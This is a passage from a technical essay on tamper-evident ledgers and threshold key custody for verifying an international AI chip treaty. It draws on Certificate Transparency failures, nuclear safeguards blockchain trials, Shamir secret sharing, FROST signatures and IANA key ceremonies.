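The root, R, depends on all four entries. To show another government that entry 3 is in the ledger, B sends the entry, e₄ and P. The other government hashes the entry to get e₃, combines e₃ with e₄ to get Q, and combines P with Q. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the ledger. This is an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing about the other three entries except two hashes.

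Each doubling of the ledger adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million, a proof for a ledger of 10 million entries needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The proof would be twice as long if the parties joined an American and a Chinese hash function, as Perry and Zhukov do with an American and a Russian one.

Proofs can also be nested. Entry 2,417 contains the root of a separate tree of 400 million captured records. To show that the 14 March record was among them, B needs up to 29 hashes to reach that root and up to 12 more to reach the root of the 2,417-entry ledger. The whole proof fits in 1,312 bytes, so a government that has never stored any of A's records can check it on a phone.

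Readers also need to know that the ledger has only grown since they last looked. Suppose three more entries arrive, making seven:

S = H(e₅ ‖ e₆)

T = H(S ‖ e₇)

R′ = H(R ‖ T).

A reader who saved the old root R needs only T to check the first four entries. If H(R ‖ T) equals the new root, those entries have not changed. This check is called a consistency proof. If somebody had changed entry 2, the tree would no longer contain R, and they would have to break the hash function to find a false T that made H(R ‖ T) equal the new root.

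The proof is longer if the number of entries in the old ledger was not a power of two. A reader who last looked when there were three entries needs four hashes (e₃, e₄, P and T). *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the limit as the number of doublings needed to grow from one entry to the ledger's current size, rounded up, plus one. For 10 million entries, that is at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

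### Two versions of the same ledger

A ledger can pass all these checks even if its custodian shows different versions to different readers. Suppose one custodian runs the website where governments consult the ledger. B files entry 2,418, a notice that it suspects A of moving chips without warning. The custodian shows this entry to B, but shows everyone else a version in which entry 2,418 is a routine seal replacement. A year later, B insists that it gave notice, but the other governments find no record of it.

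Both versions are properly built trees. B has an inclusion proof for its notice, and the other governments have consistency proofs showing that their version has only grown. Every entry in both versions carries a genuine signature, because the custodian only left B's notice out of the other governments' version. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can get around their checks this way. They mention "gossip", in which readers compare the roots they have received, but do not specify how it should work.

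Such a comparison is effective because the two versions have different roots, and no consistency proof can connect a root from one version to a later root from the other. The custodian therefore has to keep its two audiences from ever comparing roots. If B and another government do compare their signed roots for 2,418 entries, the two signatures are enough to prove that the custodian cheated.

Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness stores the latest root it has seen, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, the signature means that the root belonged to the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at that time. Another version could still exist, so readers need signatures from several witnesses. Witnesses also don't check the contents of the entries, as transparency.dev's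 *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out.

Requiring more signatures on each root increases the number of dishonest witnesses needed to support a split. If there are n witnesses and each valid root needs q signatures, two competing versions must share at least 2q − n signers, all of them dishonest, because an honest witness never signs both. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough to support a split if three signatures are required. If four are required, it takes three dishonest witnesses. Requiring all five would be safer still, but then any witness could stop the ledger by refusing to sign.

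All readers must also use the same list of witnesses. If B's allies trusted one set and A's allies another, the witnesses in each set could sign a different version of the ledger without noticing.

The witnesses must also be independent of one another. In one existing network, custodians around the world hold 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses, whose hardware and software anyone can inspect. But according to transparency.dev, a single team is responsible for the whole network. A treaty should not count 15 devices from one supplier as 15 independent witnesses, since a hidden flaw could affect them all.

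Witnessing is also still new. In 2026 Google was running test versions of its witnesses but still preparing one for full service. A smaller operator was at the same stage, according to IPng's *Certificate Transparency*, although it had tested its system with 50,000 logs.

### The record of Certificate Transparency

The best evidence on how such ledgers work in practice comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to the bank's website. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If one of them issues a certificate for the bank's website to an impostor, the impostor can pose as the bank.

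The logs make wrongly issued certificates visible, though they do not prevent them. Browsers such as Chrome require evidence that a certificate has been logged, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request. Before the logs existed, wrongly issued certificates usually went unnoticed. Browsers have since stopped trusting several certificate authorities because of what the logs revealed, according to agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021).

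However, the system protects less than its design suggests. Website owners did not want to wait hours for a certificate, so a log immediately issues a signed promise to add the certificate soon. Browsers accept the promise without checking that the certificate was added. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) found no major browser that used gossip or checked inclusion proofs by default. Chrome checks a small sample of promises, but it does so by asking Google, so users have to trust Google. The article concludes that the system mostly works as a set of countersignatures, and that the trees are largely unnecessary overhead.

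A treaty ledger could avoid most of these compromises. Its five holders can exchange roots every day, with only ten pairs to compare, whereas browsers have no natural way to find and contact one another. The ledger also grows slowly. In the invented case it gained 233 entries between early February and late April, or about three a day. An inspector can therefore wait a few hours for a receipt that contains an inclusion proof instead of a quick promise.

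Accidents have done more damage to the logs than fraud. On 30 June 2021, the monitoring service Cert Spotter computed the root of the Yeti 2022 log from its first 65,569,149 entries. The result did not match the root the log had signed. Andrew Ayer, the engineer who runs the service, traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. He took the correct hash of that entry and flipped its bits one at a time until the result matched a hash in the tree. A single bit had changed, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

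This ruined the log. The operator could not change the entry to match the faulty hash without breaking the hash function, and it could not correct the hash because the faulty root was already signed and published. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would retire the log, but stressed that there was no evidence the operator was at fault. Web users were unharmed because browsers require each certificate to be registered with more than one log.

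A treaty ledger has no such substitute, so the parties have to catch the error before anyone signs. Yeti's bit flipped before the operator signed the root. If several parties had each computed the root from the entries, their roots would not all have matched, and they could have fixed the problem. Witnesses might not have helped, since they compare roots and do not recompute the hashes of entries. This is a strong reason for every party to a treaty to keep a full copy of the ledger.

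An operator can also use full copies to repair damaged entries, as long as the tree contains the right hashes. In March 2022 the operator of another log found 370 corrupted entries and recovered the correct data from Google's copy in about half an hour (Let's Encrypt's *Oak 2022* (2022)).

In February 2017, a log run by the company Venafi accidentally produced two conflicting versions of itself. A cloud storage outage had interrupted the log's backups, and when the server restarted, it loaded an old backup and signed a root that did not fit the log's earlier history. The faulty root was available for about two minutes and reached nine monitors. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported that no valid consistency proof connected it to the next root.

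Ben Laurie, a co-author of the standard, argued for keeping the log if Venafi could show that it still contained every certificate, but in a different order. Ayer replied that any program that had received the faulty root would report an inconsistency forever, and that a signed root cannot be withdrawn. His objection seems to apply to a treaty too, because once the parties excuse one inconsistent root as an accident, a dishonest custodian will call the next one an accident as well.

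Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four involved inconsistent roots. In six others, a log promised to include a certificate and never did. The causes he identifies include poor storage systems, configuration mistakes, two probable cosmic rays and one security breach, but no dishonest operator. Certificate Transparency's reliability has therefore been tested much harder than its resistance to a hostile government.

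Several of Ayer's recommendations would suit a treaty. An operator should issue a receipt only after it has signed and stored the new root. It should keep the entries in plain numbered files, because a ledger that only adds entries doesn't need a database that can edit or delete them. The software should also not run if somebody has connected a test system to the real ledger or reused its key. Ayer estimates that his recommendations would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

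A treaty could limit the damage from any accident that still occurs by starting a new ledger every six months, with the final root of the old one as its first entry. The parties would then have to replace at most six months of records after an error. Some website logs already cover only half a year, and *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) describes closing one on schedule and releasing its archive for anyone to download.

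### Who should run the ledger

The parties could let one operator run the ledger while witnesses watch it, or they could each run a full copy. They could also use a permissioned blockchain, in which computers belonging to approved members vote on each new batch of entries. In the table, each option has five witnesses, copy holders or members, and where a vote is needed, four of the five must approve each root or batch.

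| Design | Who can keep an entry out | Who can halt the ledger | Who can create two lasting versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator with witnesses | The operator | The operator, or any two witnesses | The operator with three dishonest witnesses |
| A copy run by each party | Nobody, except from their own copy | Nobody, except their own copy | Nobody, if the parties compare roots |
| Permissioned blockchain | Any two members | Any two members | Three dishonest members |

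The single operator is cheap and simple, but it has too much power over which entries get in, because witnesses can show that it changed an entry but not that it refused one. There is a similar weakness if A runs its own log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) notes that when an organisation keeps an append-only log of its own activity, readers still depend on that organisation.

With separate copies, B can send its notice directly to all five holders, and no one can suppress it. But the holders must agree on the order, because the same entries in a different order give a different root. This made Venafi's error impossible to repair. The treaty could solve this by having each author number its own entries. At a fixed hour, the holders would exchange lists of what they had received, fill any gaps, sort the entries by author and number, and compute the root. If an author had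 sent different versions of the same entry to different holders, the holders would discover it during this exchange and have both signed versions.

The parties must also agree on the exact form of every entry. Brömme warns that two systems can produce different hashes for the same event if they record it differently. For a handover on 4 February, an American computer might write the date as 02/04 and a Chinese one as 2-4. The treaty should prescribe a single format, down to the spaces, and specify which language version the parties hash.

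A permissioned blockchain automates this agreement. This is worthwhile for a bank that handles thousands of payments a second, but it adds complicated software to a ledger with three entries a day. It also lets any two members block an entry that embarrasses them both. Separate copies with a daily exchange of roots seem better for a treaty with a few parties. Outsiders can rely on a day's root if four of the five holders sign it. If fewer sign, each copy continues to grow, and the dispute is limited to that day's entries.

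A public blockchain such as Bitcoin's could still serve as another place, besides newspapers, to publish the root. But it should not be used to establish the order of entries because, as Brömme explains, fees and delays can cause records to reach a blockchain in a different order from the events they describe.

### Blockchain trials in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear regulators have experimented with blockchains for their own records. The best documented trial is SLAFKA, which Finland's nuclear regulator, the Stimson Center in Washington and the University of New South Wales launched in March 2020. Finland was building a repository more than 400 metres underground that will take in spent nuclear fuel for about a century. Inspectors will not be able to examine the fuel once it is buried, so they will depend on the records.

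SLAFKA was a demonstration with fictional participants: two power companies, a repository and three regulators. The operators recorded each batch of material as they produced, moved or changed it. Each operator could see only its own material, while the regulators could see everyone's. The international regulator could see less detail about locations than the national one, so a shared ledger does not have to give the most senior body the most access.

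Some of the practical details would carry over to AI chips. When an operator shipped a batch, the ledger marked it as "in transit" until the recipient confirmed that it had arrived. A batch verified by a regulator kept that status only until the next change. The designers could not delete exported material from the ledger, so they transferred it to the national regulator under a code for the destination country. A chip that leaves a monitored data centre would need a similar entry.

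The trial showed that a blockchain could handle nuclear accounting and produce the required reports. The Stimson Center expects that inspectors could see changes as operators enter them, instead of waiting 30 to 60 days. But operators are used to checking a month's figures before they report them, and if regulators can see every draft, it is unclear which version is the official declaration. The Stimson Center suggests letting companies keep a private ledger and post only reconciled figures to the shared one.

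SLAFKA did not test the features that matter most between rivals. The project had no security requirements, and the designers did not specify which members had to approve a new entry. In the prototype, only the computer proposing a transaction checked that it was valid, so a dishonest member with modified software could in theory have approved its own false entries. The Stimson Center also stresses that incorrect data remains incorrect on a blockchain and physical inspections are still necessary.

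Other work was also preliminary. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes a demonstration, built at a US national laboratory, that matched records of nuclear shipments with records of their receipt. *Evaluating Member State Acceptance of Blockchain for Nuclear Safeguards* (Frazar, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2019) reports on a workshop with 15 participants from nine IAEA member states. According to the Stimson Center, the participants did not expect states to have to renegotiate their safeguards agreements to use the technology. These projects suggest that officials could accept a shared ledger, but they provide little evidence that one would withstand an attack by its own members.

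### Correcting a mistake

Since nobody may edit an old entry, inspectors correct a mistake by adding a new one, as they did when entry 2,417 superseded entry 2,409. The new entry should state what was wrong, give the corrected text in full, and carry signatures from the same offices as the original. If A alone could sign corrections to a joint finding, it could reverse any finding it disliked.

The old entry still looks valid after a correction. A could show entry 2,409 to another government, with a valid inclusion proof, and not mention the correction. That government could find the correction by searching a full copy of the ledger, but an inclusion proof cannot show that no later correction exists.

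The holders could solve this with a second, smaller tree that lists the current status of every entry by number. They would sign its root together with the main tree's root. Anyone who received entry 2,409 would ask for its line in the status tree and see "superseded by 2,417". If someone found a second mistake, the next correction would have to point to 2,417, which would prevent two rival corrections of the same entry.

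A correction can't help if someone accidentally puts a secret into the ledger. If an inspector pastes part of a customer's conversation into a comment field, it will be in five copies on three continents within hours, and nobody can remove it without breaking the tree. Kamimura therefore suggests registering only hashes of sensitive material and storing the material elsewhere. The parties could then destroy the material and keep the hash, and every proof would still work. The hash should include a random number, as the commitment to A's chip count does.

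### Finding missing entries

Numbering the entries reveals whether one has been deleted, but not whether A failed to record an event in the first place. Kamimura points out that auditors of ordinary logs can't tell a quiet period from one whose records somebody deleted.

The treaty would set fixed reporting slots, listing in advance which entries are due and when, such as a report from each site every four hours and a chip register every 90 days. A must fill every slot, even if only with "nothing to report", so everyone can see an empty one the same day. If nothing arrives within an agreed time, the custodians record the omission themselves, so A can't later claim that it filed on time.

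Some slots would open in response to an event. When the first driver signed for the camera disk in February, the ledger could have opened a slot for the next handover, with a deadline. When the second driver delivered the disk, somebody would have noticed that the first had never released it. The inspectors would have discovered the gap that afternoon, while both drivers still remembered where they had been.

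The list of expected entries has to come from outside the system that produces them, a condition Brömme sets for checking whether a log is complete. In *NovaFabric*'s own tests, the software recorded every call to an AI model that its developer expected, but it captured only about 65 percent of the evidence across all the types that each test scenario called for. If the developer had defined completeness as whatever the software could record, the result would have been 100 percent.

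Slots can't prevent A from filing a false "nothing to report", but they make hiding an event considerably riskier. A could otherwise stay silent and later say that it forgot or did not think the event was important. With slots, it has to sign a specific false statement at a known time, and B needs only one contrary photograph or witness to prove that the statement was false.

Honest parties will also miss slots because of power cuts and broken cables, so a missed slot, like lost evidence, should count as a failed check and not as a violation.

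### Keeping the timing secret

The times of entries can reveal secrets even when the contents are sealed. If A's data centre normally files three entries a day and suddenly files 30, an observer might infer that it is replacing chips to prepare for a large project. Website logs have a similar problem. Laurie and colleagues warn that people can use them to discover unannounced website names, which may hint at what software a company runs.

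The same fixed slots reduce this leak. Every four hours, A would combine its new entries into a small tree and submit only the root. Custodians and other governments would see one 32-byte hash, whether A had recorded nothing or a dozen events. B and the inspectors would receive the entries themselves.

A would need to pad each batch to a constant size, because the length of an inclusion proof reveals roughly how many entries the batch contains. A proof takes one hash for a batch of two entries and four for a batch of 16. If every batch had 16 places, with random data in the unused ones, all proofs would be the same length. A site would file 2,190 batches a year, whose roots would total only about 70 kilobytes.

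However, padding could let A cheat by sealing two contradictory reports in the same batch and later opening whichever one suited it. To prevent this, A should have to open all 16 places to B immediately, including the blank ones. The padding would then hide A's activity from everyone except B, which is entitled to check it.

Brömme suggests recording routine events in batches and important ones immediately, which is sensible for a company. Under a treaty, though, every reader would know from an entry outside the normal schedule that something serious had happened. A could instead notify B and the inspectors directly and add the entry at the next scheduled time, at most four hours later.

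Reading the ledger can leak information too. Laurie and colleagues note that when a browser requests an inclusion proof from a log, the log's operator can tell which website the user is visiting. If B had to ask a custodian for proofs about three particular chip transfers, the custodian would learn what B was investigating and might tell A. B avoids this by searching its own full copy.

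## Setting custody thresholds: how many keyholders must agree

In the invented case, the rivals A and B and three neutral custodians, C, D and E, hold copies of the ledger and control keys. Some keys sign the ledger's daily root, and others unlock evidence that the parties have encrypted and stored abroad. The custody threshold is the number of keyholders, t out of n, who must agree before a key can be used, and it determines whether the record is more likely to be corrupted or frozen. Bribing one holder could corrupt the record if the threshold were one, while losing one key could freeze it if all five had to agree.

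### Splitting a key into shares

Ordinary locks can enforce a threshold, but not conveniently. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Even a three-out-of-five rule takes ten padlocks and six keys per person.

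Shamir's solution hides the secret in a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. To require agreement from any three custodians, a dealer uses a parabola and gives each custodian one point on it.

Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and forms

q(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x².

The secret is the value at x = 0. The dealer divides each result by a prime number, here 17, and keeps only the remainder.

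| Custodian | x | q(x) | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 33 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 61 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 99 | 14 |
| E | 5 | 147 | 11 |

If A, B and C pool their shares, the standard formula for a parabola through three points gives them the weights 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7.

Any other three custodians use different weights and also get 7.

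Without C, A and B know only that the secret equals C's share minus 3. C's share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. A and B therefore learn nothing about the secret from their two shares, however much computing power they have. A real key has 256 bits, so the dealer would replace 17 with a prime of about 78 digits.

Tompa and Woll's *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters* showed that a dishonest custodian can exploit the basic scheme. Suppose A submits 14 instead of 15. The group then calculates 3 × 14 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 4. A knows that its lie lowered the result by 3, so it alone learns that the secret is 7. Tompa and Woll prevent this with a small change to the scheme. The dealer can also publish commitments to the numbers in the formula, so the custodians can check every share.

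### Signing without assembling the key

When three custodians combine their key shares on one computer, that computer has the whole key and could keep a copy. A copy matters less if the key opens a single file, since the custodians meant to open the file anyway. But anyone who copied a signing key could forge entries for as long as the key remained in use.

Threshold signatures avoid this problem. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *RFC 9591*, specify one called FROST, which takes two rounds. In the first, each chosen custodian picks fresh random numbers and publishes commitments to them. In the second, everyone hashes the message together with the combined commitments and the group's public key to get a number c. Each custodian then calculates

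zᵢ = rᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ,

where rᵢ is its random number, sᵢ its share and λᵢ its weight. (FROST uses a second random number to block a known forgery attack, which this version leaves out.) If A, B and C sign, their answers add up to

z = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) + c × (3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10) = r + 7c.

The result is the same kind that a single signer with the key 7 would produce, and anyone can check it with one public key. But the 7 never appears on any machine, and the random numbers hide each custodian's share.

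FROST has several weaknesses that matter to a treaty. A signing attempt fails if any custodian chosen for it goes silent or sends an invalid answer, though the others can identify who sent an invalid answer and try again without them. A custodian must also never use its random numbers twice. If it did, subtracting one answer from the other in the simplified formula would cancel the random number and expose the custodian's share. A signing device that restarted from an old backup, as Venafi's log server did, might reuse its numbers this way. FROST would also fail against a large quantum computer.

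Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing it. If four custodians let their machines approve whatever arrives, whoever sends the messages controls all four signatures.

A threshold signature also doesn't show which custodians took part. This could protect a small neutral state from retaliation, but it makes cheating harder to punish. If two conflicting roots appear, the parties need to know who signed both, so separate signatures from each custodian seem better for the daily root. Five 64-byte signatures take up only 320 bytes.

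Secret sharing is more useful for sealed evidence, but A and B are unlikely to trust the same dealer. The custodians don't need a dealer if each makes its own secret parabola and sends every other custodian one point on it. Each custodian then adds its own point to the points it has received. The totals lie on a combined parabola whose secret nobody knows. Shoup (2025) presents a simple way to do this for committees of up to about 13 members, more than enough for a treaty with five custodians.

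### The minimum number of custodians

Suppose that up to f custodians may collude, and up to w may refuse to act or disappear. The colluders must not reach the threshold by themselves, so t > f. The others must be able to reach it without the missing custodians, so t ≤ n − w. Both conditions can hold only if

n ≥ f + w + 1.

A treaty needs at least five custodians and a threshold of three to withstand two colluders and two absences. Shamir recommends n = 2t − 1, where n is the number of custodians and t is the threshold, because this gives equal protection against theft and loss.

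The table shows the options for five custodians, assuming that each is unavailable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Threshold | Colluders withstood | Absences withstood | Enough custodians available | Days a year without enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 99.9% | 0.4 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 97.7% | 8 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 | 77.4% | 83 |

For example, a four-out-of-five rule works when all five are available or exactly one is missing:

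0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 = 0.7738 + 0.2036 = 0.9774.

A power outage at a custodian only delays the daily root, but a lost key may be gone for good. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of professional cryptographers, learned this in its own election. IACR (2025) announced a vote to fill seven posts, using an online system called Helios. Each of the three election committee members held part of the key, and the count required all three parts, so no two members could secretly read the votes.

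One member then permanently lost their part. In a statement on 21 November, IACR (2025) called this an honest human mistake and said that counting the votes was technically impossible. It cancelled the election and started a new one the same day. It also replaced a trustee who had resigned, promised written instructions for trustees, and adopted a two-out-of-three threshold.

If each keyholder had an independent 1 percent chance of losing a key, the old rule, which required all three keys, would ruin about 3 elections in 100. The new rule, which requires any two, would ruin about 3 in 10,000, but it also lets two keyholders collude to read the votes. The society could ask its members to vote again after losing a key, whereas a treaty body that lost the only key to its evidence could not collect that evidence again.

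### Custodians who are not independent

The 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge shows that a threshold can be misleading. The bridge moved cryptocurrency between Ethereum and a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. Nine computers, called validators, held signing keys, and a withdrawal needed five signatures, but the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine.

Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains how thieves obtained the fifth signature. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, so the Axie DAO, a nominally separate organisation, let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The following March, attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee, broke into the company's systems and used the old permission to get the DAO's signature. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital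 currency tied to the dollar. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a hacking group backed by North Korea.

The threshold was five keys, but two organisations could meet it between them, and the forgotten permission let one do it alone. The cryptography worked as designed, and all five signatures were valid.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says the company had chosen a low threshold because some validators had trouble keeping up with the blockchain. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight out of nine. If each validator were unavailable 5 percent of the time, withdrawals would be possible about 93 percent of the time, down from over 99.99 percent. Ronin also replaced the old Sky Mavis validators and planned to add new ones. Both changes dealt more directly with the concentration of control.

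The theft went unnoticed for six days and was discovered only because a customer could not withdraw money. A treaty body should record in the ledger every permission to sign for somebody else, with its expiry date, and each keyholder should check daily that it recognises every use of its own key.

In the invented case, suppose that C depends on A for most of its trade, and D rents its servers from a company in A. If A can influence both, it effectively holds three of the five keys. With a threshold of three, it can open B's sealed evidence whenever it likes, while B and E together can't open A's. With a threshold of four, A and the two neutrals can't open evidence on their own, but they can still block the others from opening any.

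Custodians can also fail together by accident. If C and D use the same network provider and go offline together 5 percent of the time, the availability of a four-out-of-five quorum falls from 97.7 to 94.3 percent. The availability of a three-out-of-five quorum falls from 99.9 to 99.3 percent.

These figures leave out deliberate refusal. A is much more likely to be "unavailable" when sealed evidence would embarrass it, as Iran withheld its camera recordings. If A always refuses, a threshold of four requires all four remaining custodians, who are available together only 81.5 percent of the time. A threshold of three could be met 98.6 percent of the time.

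### Different thresholds for different powers

Custodians can sign entries, open sealed evidence, or change the rules and keys. Mistakes with each do different kinds of damage, so one threshold is unlikely to suit all three powers.

The internet's naming system sets separate thresholds for using a key and rebuilding it. IANA, which maintains the internet's central registries, manages a key that secures the top level of the directory that turns website names into network addresses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the device that signs with this key, and five of seven key-share holders to rebuild the key from a backup. The higher threshold makes sense because the device releases only signatures, while anyone who rebuilt the key outside the device could sign anything.

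For the ledger's daily root, the basic rule t > f is too weak, because colluders could get some honest holders to sign one version and the rest another. As with witnesses, any two sets of signers must overlap by more than the number of colluders, which requires 2t − n > f. With five holders and two possible colluders, the threshold must be four.

Opening sealed evidence is a more dangerous power than signing a ledger root. A forged root will conflict with the honest holders' copies, but three custodians could secretly combine their key shares and leave no entry in the ledger. Once the evidence is opened, no one can make it secret again. Storing the encrypted file under two seals helps, because conspirators then need the file as well as the key. A higher threshold also makes collusion harder, but if it is too high, A can keep evidence against itself sealed by getting one or two custodians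 to withhold their shares.

Changing the rules should require the agreement of at least as many custodians as any other power does. Otherwise custodians who wanted to open a file could first lower the threshold for opening it. If changes required unanimity, a custodian that disappeared couldn't be replaced, because it couldn't vote.

### Requiring particular custodians

A plain threshold treats all custodians alike, but A and B are unlikely to see each other as just another keyholder. They might want rules that specify which groups must agree. The table compares several such rules, again assuming that each custodian is independently unavailable 5 percent of the time.

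| Rule | Who can block it | Enough custodians available |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | Any three | 99.9% |
| Any four of five | Any two | 97.7% |
| Both rivals and two neutrals | Either rival, or any two neutrals | 89.6% |
| One rival and all three neutrals | Any neutral, or both rivals together | 85.5% |
| Five of seven shares, with two shares for each rival | Both rivals, a rival with one neutral, or all three neutrals | 98.4% |
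| B and two neutrals, for A's evidence only | B, or any two neutrals | 94.3% |

If both rivals must agree, neither can use the neutrals against the other. But A can keep its own evidence sealed forever, so the rule is useless for investigating A. Requiring one rival and all three neutrals removes A's veto but gives one to each neutral, so A could keep the evidence sealed by pressuring only one small state.

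The four-out-of-five rule already combines these two arrangements, because any four custodians include either both rivals and two neutrals or one rival and all three neutrals. Openings are therefore possible more often than under either arrangement alone, but A can still block one with the help of a single neutral.

The fifth rule adapts an idea from Shamir, who suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. If A and B hold two shares each and each of the three neutrals holds one, a threshold of five requires either both rivals and any one neutral, or one rival and all three neutrals. Two neutrals can no longer block something that both rivals want.

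Giving each state's evidence its own key would be better still. A usually knows what its own evidence contains, so it gains little by opening it. The parties therefore only have to prevent B from opening A's evidence improperly and A from blocking a proper request. If opening it takes B and two of the three neutrals, corrupting one neutral isn't enough for B to gain improper access or for A to block a proper request.

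The earlier inequality now applies to the neutrals alone. The treaty needs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 neutrals to withstand each side capturing one, and five, with a threshold of three, to withstand each side capturing two. More neutrals would probably be worth the expense if the evidence included model weights.

The custodians can build this rule by splitting the key into two numbers that add up to it, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. If the key is 7, B might hold 3, while the neutrals divide 4 among themselves so that any two can recover it. B learns nothing about the key from its 3, because the other number could be anything from 0 to 16.

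A reasonable arrangement for the invented case would therefore be:

- four of the five holders to sign a root
- B and two neutrals to open A's evidence, and A and two neutrals to open B's
- both rivals and two neutrals to change the rules

Any group able to change the rules could already use the other two powers, so it would gain nothing by changing the rules first. This design is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

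### Key ceremonies

Custodians also need to know that they received genuine shares and that nobody copied the key while creating it. IANA addresses this with key ceremonies, scripted events in which officers and staff use the key in front of witnesses. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), it broadcast the ceremony of 12 August 2026 live from California and published the audit footage.

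The officers' smart cards stay in safe deposit boxes at the facility, and each officer keeps the key to a box. Every card has the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its policy, so security depends on guarding the cards and requiring three officers to remain present while the device is active.

IANA also has a strict rule for moving keys. Couriers carry backup copies between facilities in sealed bags, and if anybody loses track of a bag before the key enters service, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. The camera disk in the invented case would fail this test because one driver handed it to another without a signature. The rule is practical for new keys because IANA can make a replacement, but inspectors can't remake the recording of 2 February.

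The 21 active keyholders listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 17 countries, but both facilities are in the United States. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* records a ceremony in California, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) records the previous one in Virginia. The US government could therefore prevent foreign keyholders from reaching the key equipment. An AI treaty should instead keep its key equipment in at least two neutral countries, each with everything needed to carry on alone.

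IANA can also sign further ahead. Its April ceremony produced signatures for July to September, so it had two months to recover from a failure. A ledger's holders can't sign next month's roots in advance, because the entries don't exist yet. They need to sign remotely every day, which exposes their devices to more risk than a box in a vault faces. They could still hold a formal ceremony each quarter to create a new encryption key for that quarter's sealed evidence. A leaked key would then expose at most three months of material.

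One option in a 2008 US government consultation, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have split the internet's root key among several organisations and required some or all of them to sign. IANA's eventual design instead keeps the working key whole inside secure devices at facilities run by one operator. Rival states would probably prefer something closer to the split key, since neither would trust the other to run the devices.

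### Replacing custodians

If a treaty lasts for decades, most of its original custodians will leave. In IANA's scheme, only four of the 21 people who took up posts in 2010 still hold them. Under its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA excludes people affiliated with the organisations that run the system, checks candidates' backgrounds and keeps a pool of approved substitutes. It may dismiss officers who cannot attend at least one ceremony a year. It can require officers to retire after five years, but normally replaces no more than one per ceremony so that experienced people remain.

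IANA also makes its recovery shareholders prove once a year that they still have their shares. This check reveals a lost share while enough others remain to replace it. The policy calls for a recovery procedure once two of the seven shares are permanently lost, because the remaining five are the minimum needed. Treaty custodians could run a similar check every month, in which each custodian's device answers a random challenge that can be answered only by using its share.

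When a custodian leaves, the others should change all the shares, even if they keep the same key. They do this by adding a new random parabola whose value at zero is 0. In the earlier example, adding 2x + x² gives

q(x) = 7 + 5x + 6x²,

and the five shares change from 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11 to 1, 7, 8, 4 and 12. A, B and C still get the right answer:

3 × 1 − 3 × 7 + 8 = −10, which is 7 after adding 17.

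Suppose a thief stole A's old share, 15, last year and steals B's and C's new shares, 7 and 8, today. The same calculation gives 45 − 21 + 8 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 15 instead of 7. Shamir recommends changing the shares frequently, so that a thief has to steal enough of them between one change and the next.

The parties can't raise a threshold from three to four just by distributing new shares of the same key, because nobody can prove that the custodians have destroyed their old shares. Any three who kept theirs could still recover the key. The parties have to create a new key, encrypt the evidence again and destroy every file encrypted with the old key. This is another reason to keep encrypted evidence in a guarded vault instead of sending copies to everyone.

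New signing keys raise a simpler problem, since every reader has to learn the new public key before relying on it. Mitchell, who directs IANA's technical services, announced that IANA would publish the next root key in January 2025, nearly two years before the planned switch in October 2026. This gave computers around the world time to receive the key and allowed IANA to switch early in an emergency. As the switch approached, Wessels and Arends (2026) reported in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the process had gone smoothly. A treaty's keyholders could likewise enter their next public keys in the ledger while the old ones are still in use.

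### Silence, and who gets a key

Researchers have also proposed using thresholds to let governments approve large AI training runs before they start. Some versions require every government to sign, while others require only a majority. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies the idea as speculative and notes that no prototype exists. Unanswered questions include what happens when a signatory does not respond, who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys and how much delay the approvals would cause. Ansari adds that proposals for several countries to share the power to disable chips also lack a detailed design.

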